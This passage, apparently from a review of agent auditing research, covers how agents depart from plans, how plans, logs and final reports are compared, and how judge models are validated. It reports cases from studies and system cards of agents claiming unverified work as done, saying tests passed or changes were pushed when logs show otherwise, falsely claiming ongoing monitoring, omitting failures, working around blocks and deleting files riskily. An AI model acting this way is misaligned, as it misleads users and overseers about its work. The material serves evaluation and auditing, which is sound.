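Oota and colleagues studied whole plans, using three open models and four sets of tasks: household chores in a simulator, bug fixes, and two sets of website tasks. Before starting, the model chose one of four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, while a sequential plan can be revised after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals with their own steps. A search plan lists several approaches to try separately and compare. The researchers gave the plan either to an ordinary step-by-step agent, which could read the plan but could also depart from it, or to an executor built for that type of plan.

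They scored follow-through in two main ways. For the ordinary agent, a rule-based program looked for every checkable step in order, allowing extra actions in between. Separately, a language model rated adherence from 0 (no meaningful part of the plan) to 3 (nearly all of it). If the agent had explicitly revised its plan, the model was instructed to use the revised version. That is fairer than holding an agent to a plan it has openly abandoned, but the instructions do not define a valid revision.

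The ordinary agent often departed from its plan. Depending on the model, it passed the order check in 28.2% to 44.6% of runs on one set of website tasks and 12.1% to 25.4% on bug fixes. The paper's abstract gives 22–45% for three of the task sets, which leaves out the lowest result. On the other website tasks, the results table gives 42.2% to 67.9%, but the paper's text gives a narrower, higher range.

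Agents followed longer plans much less often. In the household tasks, they followed 36.5% to 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, 4.8% to 21.4% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. They also did badly at following hierarchical plans, partly because these tend to be long.

These figures are rough. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, they agreed on only 71% (kappa 0.35), and the program agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. It seems harder to judge whether an agent kept its plan through a long, meandering run than whether it founded a particular city.

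The specialised executors completed more of their plans, but the completion rates depend heavily on the scoring. In the household tasks, they completed 79% to 85% of the steps in hierarchical plans and 100% in sequential ones. The 100% may be partly because a sequential executor rewrites the rest of its plan as it goes, so a step it abandons can disappear from the plan. In the bug fixes, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, of which the executor completed an average of 2.0, but each run was limited to 24 actions. An agent that runs out of actions has not dropped the rest of its plan, so an auditor should check how the run ended before counting unfinished steps as dropped.

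With the best type of executor, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on bug fixes. The household gain came from the search executor, which typically makes three or four attempts at each task. Extra attempts explain only a small part of that gain, because an ordinary agent without a plan reached 53% with three attempts and the same kind of judge to choose among them. But the executors also change how the agent plans, so the comparison does not show that the ordinary agent failed because it did not follow its plan.

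Departing from a plan can even help. Liu and colleagues found some bugs that agents fixed only when their instructions didn't include reproducing the bug first. With that step included, the agents wrote faulty tests and then kept changing the code to pass them. Overall, though, agents fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan.

### Why some rates are near zero and others are not

Wang found that poker agents contradicted their labelled decisions less than 2% of the time. In real coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and Oota and colleagues found that agents departed from most of their plans. The studies count different things, so all of these results can be right.

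One difference is that a plan has many steps, and a strict count treats it as followed only if the agent follows every step. If an agent follows each step with probability p, independently of the others, it follows a whole plan of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99.3% per step, roughly the rate for Haiku in Wang's study, an agent would follow 96% of its six-step plans. To follow only 27% of them, about the best result in the household tasks, it would have to follow each step about 80% of the time. Strict counting therefore explains only part of the gap between Wang's rate and Oota and colleagues', and the agents in the household tasks must also have departed from individual steps more often.

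The delay between deciding and acting probably explains much of the rest. A poker agent moves as soon as it has decided, but an agent following a plan reads several results before it reaches the sixth step, and any of them might justify a change or make it lose track of the plan. Replanning cannot explain everything, since agents in the promise study also dropped actions that nobody had cancelled.

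*FlowPlan* (2026) falls in between. Its coding agents record a plan for a repair and then edit the code, and the edit matched the plan in 91% of sessions. The task is much more complicated than a poker move, but the action comes soon after the plan. The agents had more trouble choosing the repair, as only 59% of their plans were even partly correct.

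## Checking whether the agent said that it had not acted

If the action is not in the log, the auditor next checks whether the omission was silent. The auditor looks in the agent's reasoning for a reason not to act, and in its messages to the user for an admission that it had not acted.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on how the company tested the model before release, describes a likely case. In a three-day session, an Anthropic employee asked the model to run a live scan and check that the scan produced the right billing figures. The model listed this task several times and once described it as "still outstanding". The scan ran only after a long series of repairs. The model then reported that it was done and asked whether the employee needed anything else, without having looked at the billing output. The employee had to repeat the request.

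### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Comparing three records can reveal a case like this. The plan is what the agent wrote it would do, the log is the scaffold's list of tool calls, and the report is what the agent told the user afterwards. In the billing session, the plan included checking the figures, the log contained the scan but no check, and the report gave only the scan's status and the number of findings. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the scaffold writes the log, so the log is the best evidence of what the agent did. It can still be incomplete, for example if the agent started a second agent that ran the tests and kept its own log.

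For each planned action that fell due, the auditor can combine the log and the report as follows:

| Action in the log? | What the agent told the user | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | That it acted | Reported action |
| Yes | Nothing about the action | Unreported action |
| No | That it did not act | Disclosed gap |
| No | Nothing about the action | Silent gap, unless the reasoning gives a reason |
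| No | That it acted | Gap with a false claim |

In some reports, the agent hints at an omission without admitting it. A user who reads "I recommend running the tests before you merge" cannot tell whether the agent ran them. The safest rule is to count a statement as a disclosure only if a reader would learn from it that the action did not happen. The disclosure may also come before the final message, so the auditor should read everything the agent sent the user after the action was due.

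An auditor should separately record a reason that appears only in the agent's reasoning. Records often lack the reasoning, however. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 11.5% of records contained any, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, which suggests that the scaffolds saved summaries. An auditor can use such a record to establish that the agent did not tell the user, but not that it never wrote down a reason.

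### Three measures for thousands of sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published their comparison of the three records in September 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 83% of their 5,851 sessions. The researchers treated the agent's last message as its report. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 both to extract the plans and to divide the reports into claims.

A sentence and a tool call are hard to compare directly, so they sorted steps, calls and claims into six types. The main ones are READ (opening or searching files), WRITE (creating or editing them) and EXECUTE (running commands or tests). Suppose an agent plans to read a configuration file, update a function and run the tests, but never runs them:

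- **Plan (P):** READ, WRITE, EXECUTE
- **Log (L):** READ, READ, WRITE, READ, WRITE
- **Report (R):** "I updated the function, and the tests pass", or WRITE, EXECUTE

*Divergence* is how far the log departs from the plan:

Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of items that appears in both the plan and the log in the same order, with other items allowed in between. |P| is the number of planned steps. Here the plan and the log share READ and WRITE, in that order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

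*Omission* is the share of logged actions that the report leaves out:

Om = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

Each claim can match at most one action. The claim about updating the function matches one of the two edits, and the claim about the tests matches no action, so omission is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

*Repair* is positive if the report resembles the plan more than the log:

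Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Both items in the report appear in the plan, but only one appears in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2, or 0.5. If the agent had run the tests at the end, divergence and repair would both be zero.

Many sessions lacked a plan or a report, so the measures cover different numbers of sessions:

| Measure | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
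| Omission | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Repair | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |

#### What the reports left out

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. When a model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, it scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Both figures are low mostly because reports are short, and few users would want to read about every file that an agent opened. The median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims, which can match at most 7% of those actions.

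Omission counts actions that an agent took but left out of its report, so high omission does not show that agents were silent about actions they did not take. The study's count of negative claims, such as "I did not modify the config", is more relevant. These made up about 5% of all claims, or roughly one for every five reports, so most reports contained none. But the researchers did not count how many missing actions the agents could have disclosed, so this figure does not give a rate of silence.

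#### Abandoned steps and later corrections

The average share of planned steps that agents abandoned, 27.7%, may be too high because agents were right to drop some of the steps and Haiku had invented others. It may also be too low because the six types are so broad that they can hide a missing action. One agent reported "All tests pass" although every command it had executed was a text search through the test files. Those searches count as EXECUTE, as a real test run would.

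Divergence did not predict whether a developer later changed or deleted the agent's code. The odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference, but the 95% confidence interval (0.74 to 1.35) allows for a moderate effect in either direction. Later edits are also a poor test of whether a skipped check mattered, because a developer has nothing to correct if the unchecked code works and may not notice if it doesn't. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions with later corrections, a small difference that the paper's abstract leaves out.

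#### Did the reports follow the abandoned plan?

Reports resembled the plan more than the log (positive "repair") in only 38.7% of sessions. But repair rose steeply as the plan and log diverged, increasing by 0.77 from full agreement to none. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents depart from their plans, their reports drift back towards those plans.

Part of this rise follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and repair cannot be positive. The highest possible repair score increases with divergence, so even reports unrelated to their sessions might show some increase. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, which barely changed the result, but this does not remove the link between the formulas. They could test the link's effect by swapping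 reports between sessions and measuring how much of the increase remained.

Even if the whole effect is real, it does not show that agents intend to mislead. A model might use its plan as an outline for the summary, and the researchers say that their data cannot distinguish between such explanations. The measure also can't establish that a report is wrong about the outcome, since untested code can still work. An honest report might score badly too, because the study assigns types by cue words. For example, "I did not run the tests" could count as EXECUTE unless the auditor first removes negative claims.

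### A model judge that failed its check

The researchers also checked how many claims in the reports the log supported. A program could match a claim to the log if it named a file or command. A language model judged about half of the claims, mostly those that the program could not match. Using both methods, the researchers found 35.3% of claims unsupported.

Before relying on this figure, the researchers took 99 of the model's verdicts, hid them, and decided by hand whether an action in the log supported each claim:

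| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: supported** | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| **Person: unsupported** | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| **Total** | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model and the person agreed on 29 + 26 = 55 claims, or 55.6%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the model and the person each accepted claims at their actual rates but independently of each other. The person accepted 36 claims and the model 66, so by chance both would accept (36/99) × (66/99), or 24.2%, of the claims. Both would reject (63/99) × (33/99), or 21.2%. Expected agreement is therefore 45.5%, and kappa is (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455), or about 0.19, which is much closer to chance agreement (0) than to perfect agreement (1).

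The model also erred mostly by being too lenient. It accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only 7 that the person accepted. One claim that the person rejected was "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local", from a session whose log contained no command that pushed anything. Accepting claims like this one is the most harmful kind of error in an audit for false claims, because they then never reach a human reviewer.

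The researchers used a stratified sample, drawing claims from each category of the model's verdicts instead of at random from all claims. This ensures enough examples of each verdict, but the overall agreement and kappa then depend partly on the mix the researchers chose. If the model accepted 800 of 1,000 claims in normal use and were as reliable on each verdict as it was in the sample, agreement would fall to 51% and kappa to 0.13.

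An auditor can use the same hand-coded sample to correct a count. In the sample, the person confirmed 44% of the model's acceptances and reversed 21% of its rejections. If those rates hold for the 1,000 claims, of which the model accepted 800 and rejected 200, about 394 claims are supported (44% of 800 plus 21% of 200) instead of 800. The correction works only if the auditor draws the sample at random within each category, and a sample of 99 leaves a lot of uncertainty.

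Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion from the 35.3% because the judge model that produced it had failed validation. They regard it as a lower bound, since the judge erred in the agents' favor. They kept the omission results, reasoning that such errors would count unreported actions as reported, so the true omission rate could only be higher. Plan extraction passed its own check, scoring 0.81 against a threshold of 0.75 that they had set beforehand.

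They had first coded the 99 claims with a third option, "partial", and used it for 77% of them. That left too few clear decisions for a useful comparison, and kappa was only 0.11. Requiring a yes or no fixed this, although some claims may have no clear answer. Having a second person code the same claims would show how often people agree with each other, which limits how much agreement to expect from a model.

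### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI see far more agent sessions than outside researchers do, and their system cards for 2026 describe many skipped checks and undisclosed failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives counts from 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version inside the company:

| Problem | Count | Share of 886 |
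|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented details that it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one of the 16 cases, the model rebuilt a workflow for reporting revenue. It ran several checks without starting the workflow, skipped the required test run, and told the user that it had "verified end-to-end" that the workflow was sound. The workflow failed as soon as the user started it. In another session, the model opened a test session for a suspected security problem, did nothing in it, and wrote up the problem as a finding. When the user asked for proof, the model checked the test session and found "zero events". Both claims were false, but they may not be judgment-action gaps, because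 the published excerpts do not show whether the model had concluded for itself that it should run the tests.

The counts also don't measure the rate of skipped checks. Claude itself searched the transcripts and was prompted to look for clear and apparently fixable problems or for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, so a minor omission would not qualify. Anthropic gives no figures for how often people agreed with these labels. Such figures would be useful because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge performed poorly.

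A report that is true at first can also become false later. The Anthropic card for Opus 4.8 describes a user who asked the model to watch proposed code changes and fix any that failed their tests. The model started other agents to watch them, but those agents stopped without notice, and the model kept telling the user that it was monitoring. It wrote itself a note about the problem and then repeated the mistake. More than a thousand turns later, the user asked whether it was really watching, and it replied, "Honestly — no." The last scheduled check had lapsed several turns earlier. An auditor who found one check in the log and marked the commitment as kept would have missed the failure, because a promise to monitor something requires repeated action.

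#### Tests of disclosure

Anthropic also tests disclosure directly by giving a model the transcript of a coding task that went partly wrong, for example with failing tests or a missing feature, and asking for a summary. The request doesn't mention the problems. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but better than the other Claude models tested.

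These rates do not carry over directly to normal use. The model under test did not do the work it was summarising, and the transcripts are shorter than many in which Anthropic sees the problem. Anthropic also chose transcripts in which the original model had misled the user, so they are unusually likely to tempt the tested model to do the same. The improvement between models is more informative than the rates.

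In another test, the model analyses data with code that handles some values wrongly. The main failure is close to a judgment-action gap, because the model notices the questionable code and reports the resulting numbers anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this, while Opus 4.8 never reported false numbers. Mythos 5 always identified the flaws but sometimes left them in place. In one example, the code counted two people with no recorded age as zero years old. Mythos 5 told the user that this skewed the results, described it as the script's "convention", and offered to change it. Mythos 5 did disclose the problem, but calling an error a convention makes it easier to overlook.

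An agent may not disclose what it saw even when instructed to. Anthropic gave models problems whose answers they could come across by accident in restricted files. Even when told to report any leaked information it saw, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of those episodes. Claude models usually admitted seeing the information when a follow-up message asked specifically about it. This test concerns what the agent saw rather than what it failed to do, but it suggests that a direct question can recover facts missing from a final report.

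OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test of misleading final messages in coding tasks. The test counts false claims about completed actions, verification, continuing background work and access to tools. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a second test, the task normally required a web search but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

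OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to produce dishonest answers, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage dishonesty. The results therefore compare the two models under unfavourable conditions and do not estimate how often users receive a misleading report.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the new model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had completed a task. In everyday use at Anthropic, however, it still exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims.

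## Finding where the failure arose: observation, conclusion or action

Once an auditor has found a missing action, the next step is to find where the run went wrong. An agent can misread its situation, read it correctly but draw the wrong conclusion, or draw the right conclusion and not act on it. Suppose a coding agent changes a function and runs the tests, and two of them fail. The agent hands the code over anyway. Its transcript might contain any of these sentences:

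| Step that failed | What the agent wrote before handing over the code |
|---|---|
| Observation | "All the tests pass, so this is ready." |
| Conclusion | "Two tests fail, but no user will notice, so this is ready." |
| Action | "Two tests fail, so I should fix the function first." |

Only the agent that wrote "I should fix the function first" shows a judgment-action gap. The user receives the same broken function in all three cases, so a score based on the final code cannot distinguish the failures. Such a score would also miss all three if the function worked and the two tests were out of date, because every version of the run would get full marks.

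An auditor can make three comparisons from the transcript that the score does not allow. The auditor first compares the tool results with the agent's description of them, then checks whether the agent's conclusion follows from that description, and finally compares the conclusion with the action. The second check uses the agent's own description so that one misreading does not count as two failures. Wang split the poker errors in much the same way.

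One failure can also cause another. A Civilization agent that writes "check victory progress" but never does so may later believe that no rival is close to winning. This misreading began with a missing action. An auditor counting gaps can record both failures, but explaining why the run failed means choosing one, and researchers choose differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* reports that the labels in Who&When, an existing collection of failed runs, typically mark the first mistake. The paper instead selects the failure that best explains the bad outcome, because capable agents often correct their early mistakes.

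Misreadings are probably more common when the agent has to find its own information. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that diagnose faults in computer systems and must decide which logs and measurements to fetch. The agents often never fetched the evidence they needed, but seldom ignored evidence they had. A final score would count either failure as a wrong diagnosis.

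### A supply task that separates noticing from responding

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) describes a task in which the agent receives most of its information automatically. The agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. It cannot directly see six conditions that can go wrong: demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal route. A weekly dashboard shows imperfect signs of trouble, such as how many days ships are waiting to dock.

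The agent must write a rationale with every weekly order, so each run contains 26 statements of what it thought was happening. Delay is expensive because sea freight, which starts at $4 a unit, takes about three weeks. Air freight takes one week but costs $15 a unit, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

To measure whether the agent noticed a problem, the researchers had a small language model list the conditions that each rationale described as a current problem. To measure how well it responded, they compared its total cost with the costs of two automatic policies facing exactly the same events:

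- **The simple rule** ignores all signs of trouble. Each week it orders enough to bring the stock on hand and on the way up to about 93 units.
- **The reference policy** receives the same weekly observations as the agent. It uses them to update the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures, and chooses the cheapest option from a short list.

The agent's skill score is the share of the possible saving that it achieved:

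skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 of a possible $2,169, for a score of 0.26. An agent that costs more than the simple rule gets a negative score.

The agent and the reference policy get the same observations, so the agent cannot fall short merely because the policy sees the true state of the port and it does not. Deb and Krishnan say earlier benchmarks could not rule out this explanation. The one remaining difference is that the reference policy knows the exact probabilities with which problems start, continue and end, whereas the agent gets only a description in words.

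The researchers ran four models once in each of 50 scenarios, which together contained 283 periods of trouble:

| Model | Problems noticed | Skill score | Scenarios in which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 |

All four models noticed most problems, typically in the week they began, but their costs differed widely. Grok and DeepSeek noticed problems slightly sooner than the others, yet on average did worse than a rule that ignores the problems. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in acting, not in reading the situation. The detection figures support this, but they do not penalise false alarms, so an agent that named all six problems every week would score 100%.

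#### Wrong conclusions that look like missing actions

Deb and Krishnan call their result a "knowing-doing gap", but their measures do not separate a wrong conclusion from a missing action. An agent that writes "the port is congested" has described its situation but has not said what it should do.

The main example is a wrong conclusion. In week 16, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested and skipped that week's sea order. Its later sea orders were held up by the blocked port, and by week 22 it had no stock left and 104 units in transit. It wrote that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline" and ordered nothing. The weeks without stock cost between $660 and $823 each, while the reference policy kept placing modest orders that arrived once the port cleared. Claude acted on its conclusion, but the conclusion was wrong because it counted the trapped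 units as usable supply.

When the canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also diagnosed the problem correctly but made the opposite mistake of doing too much. It fixed its freight price for four weeks, flew in extra units, and ordered 80 more by sea, although it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week.

Some of the apparent inaction may have been sensible. GPT-5.4 never ordered an inspection in 63% of the scenarios with serious quality problems, although it mentioned those problems. An inspection recovers about 70% of the defective units. At the benchmark's worst defect rate of 6%, a delivery of 20 units contains 1.2 defective units on average. Each costs $15 to rework and at most another $20 in lost sales, so the inspection would save at most about $29 on average, less than its $40 cost. GPT-5.4 also never fixed its freight price in 87% of the scenarios with a price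 spike, but fixing the price after it has risen only locks in the high price.

The researchers also report that in scenarios with long disruptions, the agent ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when it had correctly named a problem, depending on the model. Across all scenarios, the rate was 26% for both GPT-5.4, which had the highest skill score, and DeepSeek, which had the lowest. A shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier, so these rates don't measure how often the agent failed to act. All four models also ran short more often in the troubled weeks they diagnosed than in those they missed, probably because severe problems are easier to notice.

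### Needing a tool and calling it

Calling a calculator is a yes-or-no choice, unlike a supply decision, which has many possible answers. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared when models need a tool with when they call it. They tested four small open models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool.

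The researchers defined need separately for each model. They had it answer every question ten times without the tool, and counted the tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were correct. This is a strict standard, since a model that is right nine times out of ten "needs" the tool. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. Llama-3.2-3B produced these results on the arithmetic problems:

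| | Called the calculator | Did not call it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed it** | 526 | 1,559 | 2,085 |
| **Did not need it** | 600 | 1,315 | 1,915 |

The model skipped the calculator in 1,559 of the 2,085 cases in which it needed it, or 74.8%. The paper's main measure, the mismatch rate, adds the 600 unnecessary calls to these and divides by all 4,000 problems, which gives 54.0%. That was the highest rate of the four models on arithmetic, where the lowest was 26.5%. On factual questions, the rates lay between 30.8% and 41.8%.

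The mismatch rate can be misleading about missing actions because it also counts unnecessary ones. Qwen3-4B had the lowest rate on arithmetic, 26.5%, but it skipped 581 of the 834 calculator calls it needed (69.7%). Qwen3-8B had a higher mismatch rate, 41.7%, but skipped only 140 of 578 needed calls (24.2%). Most of its mismatches were unnecessary calls, which waste some time but seldom do harm.

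#### What the probes found

To find where the mismatch arose, Cheng and colleagues trained two probes on the models' internal activations, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and the other to predict whether it would call the tool. They treated the need probe's output as the model's "cognition" and compared it with the actual need and with the call. They did this for the two models with 8 billion parameters. In most mismatches on both sets of questions, the probe correctly predicted whether the model needed the tool, but the model then did the opposite.

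The two probes also relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations just before the model began its answer. The researchers compared the patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. They repeated this part of the analysis on a model with 70 billion parameters, where the similarity was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. They did not trace individual cases on that model.

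These results show that the activations contain information about whether a call is needed that the model does not fully use. When the researchers forced a call whenever the probe indicated that one was needed and blocked calls otherwise, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

But a probe detects information inside a model, and these models had written nothing about needing a tool. That information may fall well short of a belief. Long calculations are harder, so a probe could predict need partly from the length of the problem, even if the model had not recognized that it should use a calculator. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the form of an arithmetic problem reveals its difficulty and that their evidence about "cognition" is only correlational.

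The method also favours the finding that the fault arises between recognising the need and making the call. The researchers trained the need probe to match the actual need, so it will tend to be right, and most errors must appear at the call. A model that had never assessed its own ability could produce the same pattern if its activations reflected the difficulty of the problem.

### Recognising a risk when asked

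Other researchers ask the model directly for its view. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that call an action risky when asked also avoid taking it. They ran agents in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, and collected 328 runs containing a risky action. In one run, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

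The researchers turned each run into three tests:

1. **Knowledge:** the model reads a short summary of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky.
2. **Identification:** the model reads the actual run, including the risky action, and says whether it is risky.
3. **Execution:** the model takes over the run just before the risky action and continues the task. A language model then rates the safety of what it does from 0 to 3, and only a 3 passes.

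The nine models dated from 2023 to early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They passed the knowledge test in at least 98.5% of cases. The average pass rate was 78.2% for identification and 13.3% for execution. The best model reached 25.6% on execution. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 99.4% on knowledge, 88.4% on identification and 15.6% on execution.

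The drop is large, but the tests differ in difficulty. "Yes" is always the correct answer in the knowledge and identification tests, so a model that called everything risky would get full marks. The execution test requires the top safety rating, so a model can fail it with an action that is only slightly risky. The researchers also chose these situations because an agent had already done something risky in them, which makes the execution results worse than they would be on ordinary tasks.

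The studied agents may also have had the relevant knowledge but drawn no conclusion from it because they did not consider the risk while working, which would be a failure at the conclusion step. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the execution pass rate from 18.3% to 55.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 15.6% to 69.2% for DeepSeek-R1. These large gains suggest that many of the agents had not been weighing the risk until reminded, although the guidelines also told them how to behave.

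### Stated values and the advice that follows

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), a study of values, also obtains the model's judgment separately, but then examines its reasoning as well. The study used 4,941 scenarios in which a person asks for advice about a dilemma. The "action" is the advice itself, so no tools are involved.

In one task, the model classified each of ten broad values, such as security, achievement and tradition, as one its advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. In another task it gave the advice directly, and in a third it wrote four steps of reasoning first. Language models then labelled which values each reply encouraged or discouraged. Their labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators on 240 examples (kappa about 0.62).

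The researchers scored the match between the stated values and the reply with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three labels equal weight even if one is rare. Random labels would score about 0.30. On a common set of 500 scenarios, reasoning first lowered the score for three of the four models:

| Model | Advice given directly | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
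| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make the behaviour match the principles. The differences are small compared with how far every score is from 1. Gemini-3-Flash, the newest of the four models, improved.

They also looked for values that appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its reply. This happened often with achievement, power and stimulation, and less often with security. The pattern resembles an agent reaching a conclusion and then not acting on it, but GPT-4o may have mentioned a value in its reasoning only to decide that another mattered more. Someone can give good advice about a family quarrel without mentioning power. The scoring treats a value that is absent from the reply as neutral, so a brief reply will seem to neglect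 most of the values the model said it would encourage.

An experiment with corrections gives better evidence about where the values were lost. The researchers had other models revise GPT-4o's work to match its stated values. Revising only the reasoning, and then generating new advice from it, barely changed the score (0.432 to 0.444), so correcting the reasoning was not enough to correct the advice. Revising the advice itself raised the score from 0.451 to 0.577. Some of this gain is unsurprising because the same judging method guided the revisions and scored the results. But people who compared the original and revised advice, without knowing which was which, also preferred the revised version in about two-thirds of the cases in which they had a preference.

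### Whether a separate answer counts as the agent's judgment

The risk study and the values study both compare a model's action with its answer to a separate question. That question draws the model's attention to the issue, so the answer does not show that the model reached the same judgment while it was working under instructions about something else.

Asking the question during the task does not solve the problem, because the question can change what the model does. Cheng and colleagues tested this by first asking models whether a tool was necessary, then telling them to answer the original question. Compared with runs without the first question, the models changed their decision about calling the tool in 18.2% to 49.3% of arithmetic problems and 20.9% to 34.6% of factual questions.

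The models' answers also did not reliably show whether they needed the tool. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question and never searched, so its answers and actions always matched. Yet by the researchers' definition, it needed the search tool for 228 of the 817 questions. Across the models, the mismatch between answer and action ranged from 0% to 36.4%. On arithmetic, it was below 6% for three of the four models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model tends to stay consistent with an answer once the answer is in its text. Wang's explicit poker labels may have had a similar effect.

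An auditor who still wants to ask can copy the run at the point of decision and question the copy while the original continues, so that the question does not affect the original's action. The copy has seen everything the agent had seen, but the question may still prompt a judgment that the original never made. If the agent wrote no conclusion of its own, the auditor should record the case as knowledge that the agent did not use, not as a judgment-action gap.

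The written rationales in *STOCKTAKE* are closer to what an auditor needs, because the agent writes them during the task, about the decision it is making. But they are also written on demand, since the simulation does not advance until the agent supplies one.

### How failure taxonomies code the mismatch

Many developers use a taxonomy to label failed runs, and the label may hide which step failed. MAST, the taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, places "reasoning-action mismatch" under failures of coordination between agents, although a single agent can contradict its own reasoning. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) includes a checklist based on MAST that defines the category as taking an action that contradicts the reasoning log. A model applying this definition might well overlook an agent that concludes it should run the tests and then does nothing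 further.

*Diagnosing with Insights* covers that case explicitly. Its "Action Mismatch" category has four subtypes: misuse of a tool, a missing action, substitution of one action for another, and imagined progress. But the check only compares each action with the purpose of the previous step. If an agent writes "I'll test this once the refactoring is finished" and drops the test forty steps later, each step may still look consistent with the one before it.

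Taxonomies also contain assumptions about what caused a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate a computer through its screen. It recodes reasoning-action mismatch as either a tool error or a "grounding" error, in which the agent fails to connect its intention to the right place on the screen. A grounding error describes an agent that means to press "Save" and clicks beside it, but neither category clearly covers an agent that could have pressed the button and never tried.

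*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) judged that MAST's categories could not express 39 of 50 failures chosen at random from the paper's own collection.

Automatic labelling adds its own errors. *Diagnosing with Insights* tested simply asking a language model to find the cause of a failure, and the best model, GPT-5.1, reached an accuracy of 18.15%. The paper's more structured method found the right step in 25% to 78% of the failed runs in one part of Who&When, depending on the setup, but in only 22% to 34% in the part with hand-built agent systems. A person should therefore check the labelled step before an auditor relies on it.

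### What the 13.2% figure measures

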